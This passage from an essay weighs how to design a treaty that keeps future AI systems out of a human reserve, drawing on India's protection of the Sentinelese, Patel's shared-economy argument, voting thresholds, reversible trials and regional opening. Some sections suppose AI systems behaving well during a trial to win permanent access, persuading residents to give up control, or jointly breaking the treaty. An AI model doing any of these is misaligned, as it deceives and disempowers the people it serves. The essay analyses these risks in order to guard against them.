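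Anyone who entered without a pass could be imprisoned for up to a year. A later draft, the Andaman and Nicobar Administration's *The Andaman and Nicobar Islands (Protection of Aboriginal Tribes) Amendment Regulation, 2010*, sets prison terms of up to three years for filming or poaching and up to seven for bringing in alcohol, drugs or germs.

Arab News' *Encroaching world threatens India’s last ‘uncontacted’ tribe* describes the current policy as "eyes on, hands off". Boats must stay five kilometres from the island, and police patrol the water. People still get through. The islanders killed an American missionary, John Allen Chau, in 2018. In 2025 another American, Mykhailo Polyakov, landed for five minutes with a coconut and a can of Diet Coke, hoping to become a YouTube star. He served 25 days in jail and paid a $161 fine. Police arrested two fishermen in the area in February 2026, and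 the police chief admits that patrols can't prevent every incident.

All these intruders were private individuals, and the Indian state followed its own rule. On a sealed Earth, individual residents would probably break the ban on contact even if every AI system kept its promise. A father might, for example, use a radio transmitter to seek help for his sick daughter.

India also knows very little about the people it protects. The 2011 census recorded 15 Sentinelese, the number officials could see from a distance, but the government estimates that there are 50. For the 2027 census, officials are considering heat-sensing cameras, according to The Week's *Census in Andaman Tribal Affairs Ministry may go for 'non-invasive thermal census'* (2025). AI systems could count people on Earth much more easily, but people in a sealed reserve couldn't see what the AI systems protecting them were doing.

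The Sentinelese did not choose India as their protector, probably don't know the regulation exists, and couldn't object if India changed it. The 1957 list also covered the whole of Great Nicobar, where India has begun building a port, an airport and housing, according to Boursorama's *Inde* (2026). If AI systems could amend their promise alone, humans would be in much the same position, so humans need a copy of the text, a way to check it and a vote on any change.

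It isn't clear what the islanders want, and nobody can find out by asking them. Survival International argues that they have clearly refused contact. Anstice Justin, an anthropologist from another of the archipelago's peoples, saw no hostility on visits that began in 1986, and he wants carefully regulated meetings to warn the islanders about intruders.

The neighbouring Jarawa show how a medical exception can grow. Their first significant friendly contact with the administration came in 1996, when it treated a young man called Enmei for a broken ankle and then took him home. Hindustan Times' *Andaman administration to set up primary schools for Jarawa children* reports that the administration has now approved four schools, due to open in the 2027–28 school year. Treating the ankle was right, and the schools may be good too. But a ban on contact that exempts injured people can lead to wider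 contact, so a drafter should include rules for controlling it.

### The case for a shared economy

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, thinks keeping AI systems apart from people is a mistake. He expects AI systems to outcompete people at everything, so people will live on shares, taxes and contracts and depend on the AI systems to keep honouring them. He argues the AI systems are most likely to do so if they also do well under human law.

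He compares them to well-paid American workers, who give up about 20% of their income to support old people they have never met. Few would volunteer the money, but they would be worse off as outlaws or emigrants. They might leave if the tax were 99% or if the law forbade them to work, and he thinks AI systems would too. If he is right, a wall is dangerous because AI systems outside it lose nothing when the law inside collapses.

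This argument is strongest at the beginning. People now own nearly all the factories, computers and power stations, so an AI system that leases them under human law should outgrow one that operates on its own. By the time there is a reserved Earth, though, AI systems will have their own factories. In the earlier example of unequal growth, trade with the reserve shrinks to about a thousandth of the outside economy within 20 years. AI systems then have little reason to protect that trade, while the reserve may need it more than ever.

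A reader commenting on Patel's essay raised the worry behind gradual disempowerment: groups that lose all their economic power seldom keep their political power, and people might simply be persuaded to hand over control.

A stake in human law also gives AI systems a reason to influence that law, as does Assadi's proposal to let them own property. Patel's remedy for theft therefore relies on trade, purchase and persuasion, three of the ways AI systems could come to rule the reserve.

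A treaty might preserve some of the incentive to comply that trade provides without giving AI systems influence over Earth. Each system could pledge assets in the outside economy that pass to its rivals if it breaks the treaty. The pledge could grow as the system grew, and it would give the system no land, bonds or board seats on Earth. This works only if the rivals would collect the assets, and it fails if all the systems break the treaty together. It is still a better incentive than trade worth a thousandth of their income.

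### If residents vote to open

Suppose 70% of a province's residents vote to let AI systems in, after a long and fair debate, but the promise keeps the systems out. Someone else has then made the decision for the residents, which looks much like the domination the promise was supposed to prevent.

The objection is weaker against clauses that bind only AI systems. Declining a dinner invitation does not give someone control of the host's house, and AI systems that stay out despite residents' invitations are in a similar position. The comparison is less convincing if residents need something that only the AI systems can provide, such as medical care. A clause that stops a farmer from selling her field restricts the farmer directly, so it needs a better defence.

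The best defence of keeping the reserve closed is that it protects people who can't vote yet. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, and he concluded that every law should expire by then. By that standard, a permanent guarantee and a permanent opening both let the dead rule the living. But residents who keep the reserve closed leave their children the same choice, while residents who open it may leave them land that others own and hospitals that can't run without outside help.

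This answer is incomplete, because a patient who dies while the reserve stays closed also loses the choice permanently. Drafters can reduce the conflict in several ways, but each fails in some cases.

Requiring a supermajority protects the next generation's choice by letting a minority of the present generation block the majority. The requirement should apply to opening the reserve but not to closing it again. It must also apply to lowering the threshold, or 51% of voters could first lower it and then open the reserve.

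Delays give new voters a say, but an electorate takes a long time to replace. If everyone votes from 18 to 80, only about a quarter of the voters would change in the 15 years between the two votes proposed earlier. Replacing half would take 31 years, which is longer than most people who want a cure could wait.

### Trials, regions and exits

A reversible trial seems to offer something to both sides. A province might open to contact for five years, then close again unless residents vote to renew the trial. It would have to maintain its own factories and skills throughout, or it could end the trial in law but not in practice.

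What residents can learn from the trial is a harder problem. Suppose permanent opening is worth 10 if AI systems behave well afterwards and −20 if they behave badly, and residents think there is a 70% chance that they will behave well. Opening at once is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

Suppose a trial costs 2, and residents open permanently only if it goes well. Let q be the chance that AI systems which would behave badly later still behave well during the trial. The trial is then worth

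0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × q × 20 − 2 = 5 − 6q.

If the trial always exposes bad systems, q is 0 and the trial is worth 5. The trial is better than opening at once only when q is below two-thirds. A superintelligence that wanted permanent access could easily behave well for five years, so q might be close to 1, and the trial would then be worth −1. Trials are a good way to find out whether remote surgery works or whether local drug makers survive the competition, but they reveal much less about what an AI system intends to do once residents can no longer send it away.

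Regional choice lets people who want contact have it without imposing it on everyone. However, one region's opening can lead others to open when they would rather not. Suppose ten provinces are closed and one opens. The second would rather stay closed but opens once one neighbour has, because its nurses are leaving for better hospitals. The third opens once two have, and so on up to the tenth. All ten end up open, although nine would have preferred a closed Earth. If the second province could hold out until two others had opened, only the first would open.

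It would be easier for provinces to stay closed if open ones shared the benefits of contact, for instance by selling them outside medicines at cost. The treaty could also cap the open area at a fifth of the land and exclude places that control other people's water. Under a cap, though, provinces that decide late to open may find no room left.

A right to leave helps individuals most. Moravec's emigrants had to give up their legal standing as humans and their right to live on Earth, and the shogunate's rule of 1635 also made leaving permanent. A right to leave and return would be far more useful. The girl with kidney disease could be cured at a clinic outside the reserve and return home, and her father would have one less reason to vote for opening. Poor families would need a public fund to pay for the journey. A right to leave would not satisfy a town that wants to live with AI systems without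 moving, so it works best together with some regional choice.

### What to settle first

A drafter should begin with whatever people couldn't fix later, and start early, while humans still own most of what AI systems need. Rules on voting should be among the first, because by the time the rules need changing, AI systems may already have persuaded the people who would change them.

| Order | Choice | Can people undo it later? |
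|---|---|---|
| 1 | The territory, and which AI systems the promise binds | Hardly; once machines enter, people may be unable to remove them |
| 2 | How people can amend the promise | Only through the amendment rule itself |
| 3 | The human share of the outside economy | They can give it up, but after 20 years they probably can't afford to buy one |
| 4 | The ban on AI systems owning land | Easy to relax; hard to restore after sales |
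| 5 | Protected sectors, local production and notice periods | Easy to relax; restoring them takes as long as retraining people |
| 6 | How wide to open the gate | Easy to widen; narrowing it hurts anyone who relies on what comes through |
| 7 | Prices, taxes and import limits | Yes, every year if necessary |

This order is a reason to start with gated contact, an open library and a right to travel for treatment. Residents could then widen contact one sector at a time, beginning with things they could replace within a few months. They might eventually allow open contact while still protecting land. From the first day, the treaty should allow in medicines that only AI systems can make, with large stocks, because people would die waiting for a local factory. If voters insist on open contact from the start, the drafters should still settle the first four rows before the first delivery.
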